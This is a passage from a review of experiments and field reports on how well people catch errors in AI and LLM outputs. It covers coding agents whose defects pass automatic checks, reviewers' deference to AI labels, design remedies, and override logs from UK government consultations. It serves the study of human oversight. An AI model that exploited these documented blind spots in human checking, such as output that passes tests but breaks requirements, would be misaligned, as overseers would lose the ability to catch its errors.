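| A figure from the wrong year or scope | Find the right cell | 77% |
| A figure that breaks the definitions | Understand the rules and apply them | 31% |

Participants accepted more than two-thirds of the figures that broke the rules, even though the rules appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. The rules required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company.

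People also rejected correct figures because they lacked relevant knowledge. In a table from BlackBerry, the AI's figure was right, but recognizing this required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged the figure correctly.

These rates come from very few tables. At most seven of the ten contained an error, and these errors were of several types, so one unusually hard table could account for much of the drop to 31%.

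A programming experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect the code and run their own tests. The researchers had told them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

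Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Some may have noticed a defect without managing to fix it, so the catch rate could be higher. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People rarely realised they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, the participant rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks and 10.8 minutes on the ones where they fixed the defect. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking would have caught the remaining defects. In the emissions experiment, people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly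 or not.

On two other tasks, the agent's code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Seeing such a failure may have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and overall, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

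*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested a task closer to reviewing LLM scores. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten features, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and then saw an LLM system's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. The analysis used 26 of these errors, nine too high and 17 too low.

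The experts rated how far they agreed with each score. A randomly chosen planted error had about a 77% chance of getting a lower rating than a randomly chosen correct score, compared with 50% for guessing. The conditions were favourable because the errors were large, the experts had already scored the videos themselves, and the instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong. Dong and colleagues had also excluded any error that required knowledge from outside the video, the kind that Beck and colleagues' participants found hardest.

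A reviewer's overall catch rate depends on which mistakes the model makes. Suppose a model makes 200 mistakes that anyone who reads the record carefully can see, and 100 that depend on how the organisation defines its categories. A reviewer who catches 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second catches 190 of the 300, or 63%. If a better model makes only 50 of the first kind but still makes 100 of the second, the same reviewer, checking just as well, catches 70 of 150, or 47%. The number of mistakes has halved, but the number she misses has fallen only from 110 to 80.

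### The cost of having to type a correction

Even visible errors can go uncorrected when correcting them takes effort. Beck and colleagues' participants missed more errors when they had to type the right value than when they only had to mark a figure as wrong, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Those who had to type judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark errors. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. Typing seems to have changed the kind of mistake people made without clearly changing how many they made.

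Both scores are less impressive than they look. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. Accuracy also measures only whether participants could tell which figures were wrong, not whether the values they typed were correct.

In other settings, the effect of this trade-off depends on how often the model errs. Suppose a typing requirement lowers the catch rate by 3 percentage points and the overcorrection rate by 9. With four errors among seven figures, accuracy rises by about 2 points. With one error in ten, it rises by almost 8, because reviewers see many more correct labels that they could wrongly change. A team that wants the most accurate dataset might therefore keep the requirement, but a team searching for a few serious mistakes, such as overlooked reports of lost medical care, would want to make flagging a record as easy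 as possible. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge and correct the labels, so that rejecting a label doesn't create extra work for the person who rejects it.

Offering money had no clear effect. Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was therefore worth 7.5 pence on average, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger rewards, though money can't help participants who don't understand the definitions.

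Early experience of the AI made no clear difference either. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, yet the two groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. This is mildly reassuring about the realism of planted errors, since participants who saw errors in 70% of all the figures caught no more of the later errors than those who saw errors in 40%. But even 40% is far higher than the error rate of a good model, and three figures may be too few for participants to form an opinion of the AI.

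### Sceptics catch more

Some participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey at least a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity.

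Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey. The other 1,554 joined later, when too few of the original respondents came back, and they performed much like the people who viewed AI favourably. The researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so something associated with scepticism, such as a habit of reading more critically, could explain the result.

The sceptics' advantage may also depend on the experiment's design. When most of the scored figures are wrong, people who reject more of them score better even if they are no better at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same tendency could spoil more labels than it fixes. Choosing sceptical reviewers would make most sense where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

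### Harsh marks and lenient marks

Unlike the emissions figures, which were either right or wrong, a score can be too high or too low. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work each. The work had five answers and a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers were told the score came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI grading system.

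The mark of 5 was wrong in both versions. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair mark, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off.

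| Version | Average distance from the fair mark, credited to a colleague | Average distance, credited to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues describe the distance as 22% larger, although the averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% comes from a regression that compares teachers in the same subject and county and adjusts for characteristics such as age and experience. It puts the difference at 0.302 points, which is 22% of 1.386, the unrounded average for marks credited to a colleague. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the data are consistent with either a small or a fairly large effect.

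Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reverses the result by writing that experts intervened more against a harsh mark when they believed a machine had given it. They intervened less, as the larger distance from the fair mark indicates.

For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. But the estimate ranges from 0.6 points closer to the fair mark under the AI label to 0.4 points further away, so the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh marks.

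The table also shows that teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the error was lenient than when it was harsh, whoever had made it. Generosity might explain this, because a teacher who likes to mark kindly will raise a harsh 5 towards a fair 8 but won't want to lower a lenient 5 to a fair 2. The experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing a suggestion, so it can't separate generosity from anchoring.

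For someone using an analysis tool, the size of these distances may matter more than the difference between them, because every judgement in the tool comes from a model and the user has no colleague's marks to compare it with. Even with each answer already marked right or wrong, teachers on average left about half of the harsh AI error in place. These averages don't show what share of teachers caught the error. An average distance of 1.5 could mean that half of the teachers left the 5 alone and the other half gave an 8, or that everyone gave a 6.5. The stakes were also low because no real student's grade depended on the survey, and the median teacher finished it in about seven minutes.

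In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains why people defer to a strict machine: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers who rated the marker as more able tended to leave more of the harsh error in place, and in a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect. But on average, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even in the harsh version, where the difference was smaller. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

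The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. For each of these traits, the label had no clear effect among teachers without it. The result for confidence with technology seems to fit the finding that AI enthusiasts miss more errors, but teachers can be confident with technology without liking AI. Goulas and colleagues also caution that some of the differences between groups may be due to chance.

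### How an AI label changes reading

Other experiments have found that people are more critical of work they believe an AI produced. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a known fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Everyone read comments from the same pool, but the researchers told groups different things about who wrote them.

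On a five-point scale, the flawed comments averaged 3.35 when people thought a human had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 when there was no label. The human label therefore made people less alert than usual, rather than the AI label making them more alert. People who saw the human label, or a label saying that a human had written the comment with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others. Ratings of the sound comments were similar under every label.

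An eye-tracking study, *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), suggests how this might happen. Forty people without medical training read answers to health questions and rated how much they trusted them. The researchers labelled the same answer as human-authored for some people and AI-generated for others. Average trust was 3.80 out of 5 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label. People looked at the human label more often than the AI label, and they looked at the answer more often when it was labelled as AI-generated. The study shows that a label can redirect attention, but the answers contained no planted errors, so it does not show that the extra reading would have caught more mistakes.

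These results seem to conflict with those from the Greek teachers, who were less critical of the AI when its mark was harsh. The labels referred to different things, which may explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues' participants, like Sun and colleagues', were judging a text that the AI had supposedly written, while the teachers were judging a student's work, with the AI as examiner. People may doubt an AI's arguments but still accept its harsh marking of someone else's work.

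A reviewer of LLM judgements is in the same position as the teachers, because the resident wrote the comment and the model only scored it. If the pattern carries over, scores that are too strict, such as a low rating for a good job applicant, most need a second look. This is a guess based on one experiment with one mark per teacher. Testing it would require LLM scores with some planted errors that are too strict and some that are too lenient, and a comparison group that scored the same records without seeing the model's answers.

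## Experiments on interfaces meant to improve checking

Reviewers often miss errors even when the screen shows everything they need to catch them. Designers have tried to help by changing when the model's answer appears and what appears beside it. Any such change could raise the catch rate just by making people reject more labels, including correct ones, so a fair test has to measure both the errors caught and the correct labels rejected. For example, if a new design made the bus analyst 5 percentage points more likely to reject each label, she would catch 15 more of the model's 300 mistakes but also reject 85 more of its 1,700 correct labels.

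### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Reviewers who choose a label before seeing the model's answer can compare the two, so a disagreement should make them look again. Psychologists call designs that demand this sort of effort cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people before LLM chatbots came into wide use. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to identify that ingredient. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs required people to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

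When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. The three forcing designs raised this to 27%, with no significant difference among them. They also cut how often people followed the AI's mistake from 64% to 48%. But people without the AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which implies that forcing made people about 5 points less accurate when the AI was right. A 30-second wait on each of 2,000 comments would also add almost 17 hours.

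*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) recorded people's judgements before and after they saw bad advice. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which participants could confirm or change. In the third case, the AI's rating contradicted the statements. Among people who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66% gave the rating that the statements supported. After they saw the AI's rating, 43% did, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw it from the start.

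Only 25 of the 150 people settled on the AI's answer. Another 67 chose "medium", a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. A tool's log would count those 67 answers as overrides, although all were wrong.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases with clearer evidence, gave much the same result. When the AI was wrong, people who judged first gave better initial answers but were no more accurate at the end. The AI's correct ratings improved people's own judgements in the first experiment but not in the second. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, with the AI as a second opinion and a third party to settle disagreements. An analysis tool could do this by storing the analyst's first label and sending conflicts to a colleague, but someone would then have to label every record from scratch, so the model would no longer save that work.

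*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) also found no benefit in a trial with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, who classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's advice before hearing each recording. The other half gave their own classification first and could revise it after seeing the advice. The researchers told everyone that the AI had scored 96% in tests, then made it less accurate with each set of ten recordings. It was right on nine of the first ten, then six, five and none.

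All the advice in the last block was wrong, so the doctors' accuracy there was also the share of errors they caught. It was 65% for those who saw the advice first and 52% for those who judged first. This gap may be due to chance, since the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

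The doctors' unaided classifications stayed about equally accurate throughout, so those who judged first must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure. Only six of the 48 doctors mentioned the AI's decline without being asked about it directly, although in the last block the picture of each heart sound didn't match the recording.

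Few real tools fail so completely. But the doctors also did poorly in the first block, where they scored 81% and would have scored 90% by accepting all the AI's advice. Schlicker and colleagues report no timings, but judging first requires two decisions on every record.

In all three studies, people handled the AI's mistakes better when they had not seen its advice. Judging first gives a reviewer an independent opinion, but she may still abandon it after seeing the AI's advice.

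### Warnings that the model makes mistakes

A warning is easy to add, and designers hope it will make people check advice they would otherwise accept. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI advised them on 60 images. It was wrong on all ten with one particular mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light, and right on the other 50.

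| Message before the task | Errors on the ten images, with the message | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 30% |
| Experiment 3: the same general warning | 32% | 35% |

People were about equally accurate with and without a warning on images where the AI was right, so the warnings did not simply make them reject more advice. But the general message that cut errors by almost half in the second experiment made no significant difference in the third. People who worked without the AI in the third experiment made errors on only 4% of the images that the AI got wrong, so even participants who had read the warning made many mistakes they would have avoided alone.

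Vicente and Matute recommend stating how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right. Their evidence is weak, because the results for the two wordings did not differ significantly. Ignorance of the error rate was also not the main problem, and knowing the rate doesn't tell a reviewer which labels to doubt. In the first experiment, people who had received neither message followed the AI's mistakes more than any other group, even though they estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%.

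Warnings may also reduce the errors people carry over from an AI after they stop using it. In the third experiment, participants went on to classify more images with the AI switched off. Those who had used it without a warning got 24% of the critical images wrong, significantly more than the 6% among people who had never used it. People who had seen the warning got 15% wrong, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Similarly, an analyst who reviews a model's output before labelling a sample to measure its accuracy may repeat the model's errors in her own labels and so count them as correct.

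*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo et al., 2024) tested a disclaimer attached to every answer instead of one warning at the start. Nearly 400 people answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers had arranged for the advice on the LSAT questions to be wrong about half the time.

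Among people whose first LSAT answer differed from the advice, a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information raised the share who rejected wrong advice from 44% to 56%. The share who accepted right advice rose from 66% to 71%, which could be chance. The balance between accepting right and wrong advice improved significantly, which no other design in the study achieved. The disclaimer added little time, but it did not clearly improve reliance on the jar estimates. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes, which could happen to an analyst reviewing 2,000 comments.

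The disclaimer did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers. On their own, people answered only 36% of the LSAT questions correctly, so those who rejected wrong advice often kept their own wrong answer.

### Teaching people where a model fails

If a model fails on recognisable kinds of record, users could learn to spot those records. Mozannar and colleagues tested this idea with GPT-3.5 in 2023. Software grouped the questions the model tended to get wrong, an LLM described each group, and people studied the descriptions, but their accuracy with the model's help did not improve. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

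They judge a failure pattern by two measures. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong labels that fit the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Suppose 60 of the bus comments open with a compliment before making a complaint, and the model labelled 40 of these wrongly. The coverage is 40 of the model's 300 errors, or 13%, and the error ratio is 40/20, or 2. An analyst who rejected the model's theme for all 60 comments would catch 40 errors but also reject 20 right labels.

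Stringham and colleagues treat a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, a user who avoids the model whenever the pattern applies will reject two right answers for every wrong one. That may be worthwhile if she can answer the questions well herself, or if missing an error would have serious consequences.

Their results suggest that better models may have fewer error patterns to teach users about. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns above the threshold, which covered 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which covered 11%. The automatic descriptions of patterns were also unreliable. The method from the 2023 study scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how closely its descriptions matched known patterns, so its users may have learned vague or misleading rules.

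Stringham and colleagues also question final accuracy as a measure, because a person can correctly expect the model to fail and still not know the answer. They asked 20 people, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. Participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting the model's failures, and the average improvement was large. But no group repeated the questions without the teaching, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about them twice.

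The teaching also made people worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts. Participants apparently applied the descriptions to questions where the descriptions didn't fit. A reviewer who has learned that the model misreads compliments could start rejecting correct labels on cheerful comments.

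The session, including both tests, took up to 75 minutes. That is little time for someone reviewing thousands of records, though they might have to repeat the training whenever the tool's model changed.

### Showing how sure the model is

Confidence displays are supposed to direct reviewers' attention to doubtful answers. They work only if reviewers become more sceptical of wrong answers but not of right ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this on LSAT questions. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and avoided its mistake 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Adding the AI's probabilities lowered the first figure to 55.0% and raised the second to 35.0%.

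The share of wrong answers that people caught thus rose by 7.5 percentage points, and the share of right answers they accepted fell by the same amount. Overall accuracy fell from 48.5% to 47.0%, which implies that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same two changes would lower accuracy by almost 7 points.

Marking doubtful passages had a similar effect in the study by Bo and colleagues. They highlighted each word or part of a word in red if the LLM had given it a probability below about 37% when writing it, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. With highlighting, people rejected 62% of wrong advice on the LSAT questions, compared with 44% without it, but accepted only 52% of right advice, compared with 66%. The drop in acceptance of right advice was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to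 matter if it is real. People also took longer over the highlighted advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful.

One reason may be that these probabilities measure how predictable a word was, not whether the answer is right. A model can give "harm" and "damage" similar probabilities even when it would assign the same category with either word. It can also give a wrong label a high probability.

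The same study tested advice that left people to work out the answer. GPT-4o gave an argument for one LSAT option without naming it, or the steps for estimating a jar's contents without the final sum. People rejected more of the wrong advice on the LSAT questions (63%). Relative to the time they took on their first estimate of a jar's contents, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice. They also ignored useful advice on the jars more often, perhaps because finishing the sum seemed too much trouble.

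Even a low confidence score may not make people wary of an AI's verdict. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the difficult sentences were those on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less, and the display described even 65% as "low". When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than people working alone. People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but not significantly.

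### Reasons that persuade and evidence that people can check

An explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes this distinction and proposes measuring whether a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. For the dialysis comment, the rationale "the resident praises the new shelters" is true and relevant but misleading. Highlighting the sentence about the missed appointments would let a reader see the error in seconds.

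*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2025) tested explanations and source links separately. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. When the AI was right and gave no sources, an explanation raised agreement with it from 67% to 78%. But explanations also increased agreement with wrong answers. People took no longer when there was an explanation, even though they had an extra paragraph to read.

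Source links, by contrast, made people less likely to accept wrong answers. A smaller study in the same paper, in which people questioned ChatGPT themselves, suggests why. Participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT on 11 occasions, and had checked sources on seven of them. However, of the 30 occasions when people looked at sources, they still accepted a wrong answer on four. Some links were also broken or irrelevant.

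In the larger experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves. Readers can catch such an error by checking the figures, but they may miss it if they are only looking for a confident argument.

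The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues is a stronger test of the effect of evidence, because it separated the AI's evidence from its conclusions. One group saw only the AI's search results and the passages it quoted from them. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this group was 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, the group was 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for people working alone, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong.

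Checking was slow even with help. People averaged a little over four minutes per sentence across the experiment's ten groups. At that rate, 2,000 items would take about 140 hours. Checking the evidence for a label on a short comment should be much quicker, because the source is already on the screen.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and accuracy fell when workers saw the AI's full output with its confidence. Analysts who know their data well may likewise gain little from aids that help beginners.

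Practice also complicates one of the paper's main results. Leaving the AI's least confident cases to people gave an overall accuracy of 91.3% with the quotations and 89.3% without them. But the ratings without quotations came from the first round, when workers had less experience, so practice may explain part of the difference. In the last round, the same division of work reached 90.3% without quotations.

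LLM explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. On its LSAT questions, they raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5% with LLM explanations, but only to 55.5% with expert-written ones.

The difference between the tasks may explain why these results conflict with the fact-checking results. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. A fact-checker who reads an AI's summary of web pages has to trust the summary or repeat the search. Reviewing a label is like answering an LSAT question when the comment contains enough information to check the label, but more like fact-checking when the label depends on local knowledge, such as which bus goes to the hospital.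 Even on the LSAT questions, people who were given explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Software can also use an LLM's rationales to detect its errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a trained classifier identified wrong labels of classroom talk from the LLM's stated reasons, with an F1 score of about 0.83. According to the paper, as models become more fluent, their reasons for wrong labels look more like their reasons for right ones. This also makes it harder for people to spot wrong labels by reading the reasons.

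### Arguments for and against

A tool could present arguments for both sides if one-sided reasons persuade people too easily. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared aids for people checking an LLM's output, suggests this as an alternative to explanations that recommend a decision. The paper predicts that two-sided arguments would reduce overreliance but not eliminate it.

Jain and colleagues tested a version of this by showing people one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These people did no worse than unaided checkers when the AI's original verdict was wrong, but no better when it was right. They were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the search results and quotations. The researchers suspect that people may have ignored the arguments.

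A critic that only looks for faults might help a reviewer more than two opposing advocates would, but its mistakes could also mislead her. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' output, outperformed individual people. People working with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone.

### The remedies compared

The fact-checking rows below use people working alone as the baseline. The other rows use people who saw the AI's answer without the remedy.

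| Remedy and task | Missed errors | Right answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first, clicking or waiting (meals) | Fell from 92% to 73% | Accuracy about 5 points lower | 30 seconds per item for the wait |
| Judging first (legal cases) | No significant change | Unclear | Two decisions per item |
| Judging first (heart recordings) | 48% instead of 35% in the last block, possibly by chance | Unclear | Two decisions per item |
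| Warning at the start (tissue images) | Fell from about 30% to 13–17% in two experiments; no significant change in a third | Little change | One message to read |
| Disclaimer on each answer (LSAT) | Fell from 56% to 44% | Acceptance rose from 66% to 71%, possibly by chance | Little change |
| Teaching failure patterns (general knowledge) | Not measured, but 18 of 20 people predicted errors better | Not measured separately | Up to 75 minutes, including tests |
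| Probabilities (LSAT) | Fell from 72.5% to 65% | Acceptance fell from 62.5% to 55% | A few numbers to read |
| Highlighted words (LSAT) | Fell from 56% to 38% | Acceptance fell from 66% to 52%, possibly by chance | Longer |
| LLM explanation (LSAT) | Fell from 72.5% to 52.5% | Acceptance rose from 62.5% to 89.2% | An explanation to read |
| LLM explanation (factual questions) | Rose | Acceptance rose from 67% to 78% | No significant change |
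| Source links (factual questions) | Fell | Unclear | Depends on whether people open them |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (fact-checking) | Rose | Accuracy rose from 71% to 86% | Evidence and reasoning to read |
| Search results and quotations only (fact-checking) | No significant change | Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% | Evidence to read |
| Opposing arguments (fact-checking) | No significant change | No significant change | Two arguments to read |

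## What happens in real use: logs, case reports and interviews

Organisations that use these tools usually have a log of what their reviewers changed. The simplest figure in it is the override rate, the share of the model's labels that reviewers replaced. Because these organisations rarely have planted errors or reference labels, a rate of 3% could mean that the model is nearly always right or that reviewers barely check the labels.

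Suppose two teams each review 1,000 labels and change 30, and that every change to a wrong label puts it right.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the model | 25 | 200 |
| Wrong labels that reviewers fix | 20 | 25 |
| Right labels that reviewers spoil | 10 | 5 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 12.5% |
| Wrong labels after review | 15 | 180 |

To tell the teams apart, someone has to label a sample of the records without seeing the model's answers. In a random sample of 100 accepted labels from each team, a reliable checker would find about 18 mistakes for Team B and probably one or none for Team A. Checking the 30 changed labels too would show that a third of Team A's changes were mistakes.

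Trends in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 10% to 3% over a month, the model may have improved, the records may have become easier, or the reviewers may be tired.

### Overrides in government consultations

Officials who checked the themes assigned by Consult, the UK government's tool, changed far more than 3%.

| | Scottish Government | Department for Work and Pensions (one reviewer per response) |
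|---|---|---|
| Amount reviewed | Replies to six questions from about 2,200 respondents | 70,738 responses |
| Responses changed | 40% | 27% |
| Themes added | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Themes removed | 763 | 6,498 |
| Median time per response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Answer treated as correct | The reviewer's | The reviewer's |

These reviewers clearly didn't accept everything, but the data don't show how many errors they left uncorrected. They spent longer on longer responses. In the larger trial, responses reviewed in under five seconds averaged 14 words, and those that took over a minute averaged 70. This suggests that reviewers read the responses. The Incubator for AI, the government team behind Consult, concludes that they gave complex answers the time they needed. But time is weak evidence of accuracy, because people in the emissions experiment spent as long on the figures they misjudged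 as on those they got right.

The changes were also concentrated in a few themes. On one question in the Scottish consultation, a single theme accounted for 84 of the 148 removals, and another for 70 of the 216 additions. Such consistent changes may mean that reviewers applied a theme's definition differently from the model, in which case rewording it could make dozens of separate overrides unnecessary. The log doesn't show whether the reviewers or the model applied the definition better.

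Makinson and colleagues report that the Scottish overrides made little difference to the ranking of themes, which usually matters more to policymakers than exact counts. On that question, though, the top two themes swapped places. Consult had assigned them to 318 and 277 responses, while the reviewers assigned them to 250 and 329. In the larger trial, common themes moved by half a place on average and never by more than three places.

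An annex to the larger evaluation covers additional responses, which the department received through a campaign website. Two people reviewed each of 1,000 responses to each of three questions. Consult's F1 scores against them were only about 0.46 and 0.42, so the reviewers must have changed much of its output. In a second phase, one person reviewed each of 500 responses per question, and the score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI describes this as a marked improvement in Consult's performance. Policy experts may have improved the themes between the phases, as they had the chance to do in the main consultation. But the later reviewers may also have accepted more of Consult's output, and the scores can't separate these explanations.

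In interviews, the Scottish officials said they would prefer not to check every response, but needed more confidence in the results first. They also thought they should have changed Consult's original list of themes less. They had marked many responses "Other", and on a second look often felt that a theme from the longer original list would have fitted. These are self-reports from a handful of people, and the comments about themes concern only the list, so they don't show that Consult's labels for individual responses deserved more trust.

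Departments are already planning to check less. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that officials would soon use Consult for major consultations without reviewing each response, although they would still examine the results on a dashboard. The Department for Transport, whose own tool has analysed 200,000 responses, makes formal review of individual labels optional. It prefers staff to spend their time checking the list of themes and interpreting the results.

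Consult also sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water sector. Experts then spent 22 hours checking its output, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). If that was their total working time, they spent about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all carefully. The Cabinet Office reported 83% agreement between Consult and human analysts, compared with 55% between two human teams working manually. If the analysts had seen Consult's labels and the two teams had not, the comparison would be biased in Consult's favour.

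Partial checking makes the override rate even harder to interpret. If experts open only 1,000 of 50,000 records and change 300 labels, the override rate is 0.6% of the full set but 30% of the records they opened.

### A team that revised the prompt

Some teams correct the model's instructions instead of its individual labels. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (Maddock, Leitner and Wu, 2026) describes how a product team at Google automated the sorting of comments from its satisfaction survey. A researcher used to sort them by hand, which could take several days, and the data went unused when no trained person was available. An LLM now sorts new comments every day using a short description of each category, and the results appear on a dashboard.

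The team tested the system on old comments that the researcher had already sorted, and calculated standard measures of accuracy. They then read the comments on which the model and the researcher disagreed, revised the prompt and tested it again. Unlike Consult's reviewers, the researcher had labelled the comments without seeing the model's answers, so those answers couldn't have influenced the labels. But a prompt revised to fit one set of comments will probably do better on that set than on new ones. The team also can't use old comments to test how the system handles complaints about features added since.

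Maddock and colleagues publish no accuracy figures, so the size of any improvement is unknown. An override rate wouldn't show it either, because nobody reviews each new label in the process they describe. They note that creating a test set takes some of the time the model saves. They also warn that researchers get to know their data by sorting it, so they will have to make a deliberate effort to read comments once a model does the sorting.

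### Checking as a weekly job

Most experiments last an hour or two, too short to show how people feel about checking AI output as a regular duty. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students and had to comment on at least five conversations a week.

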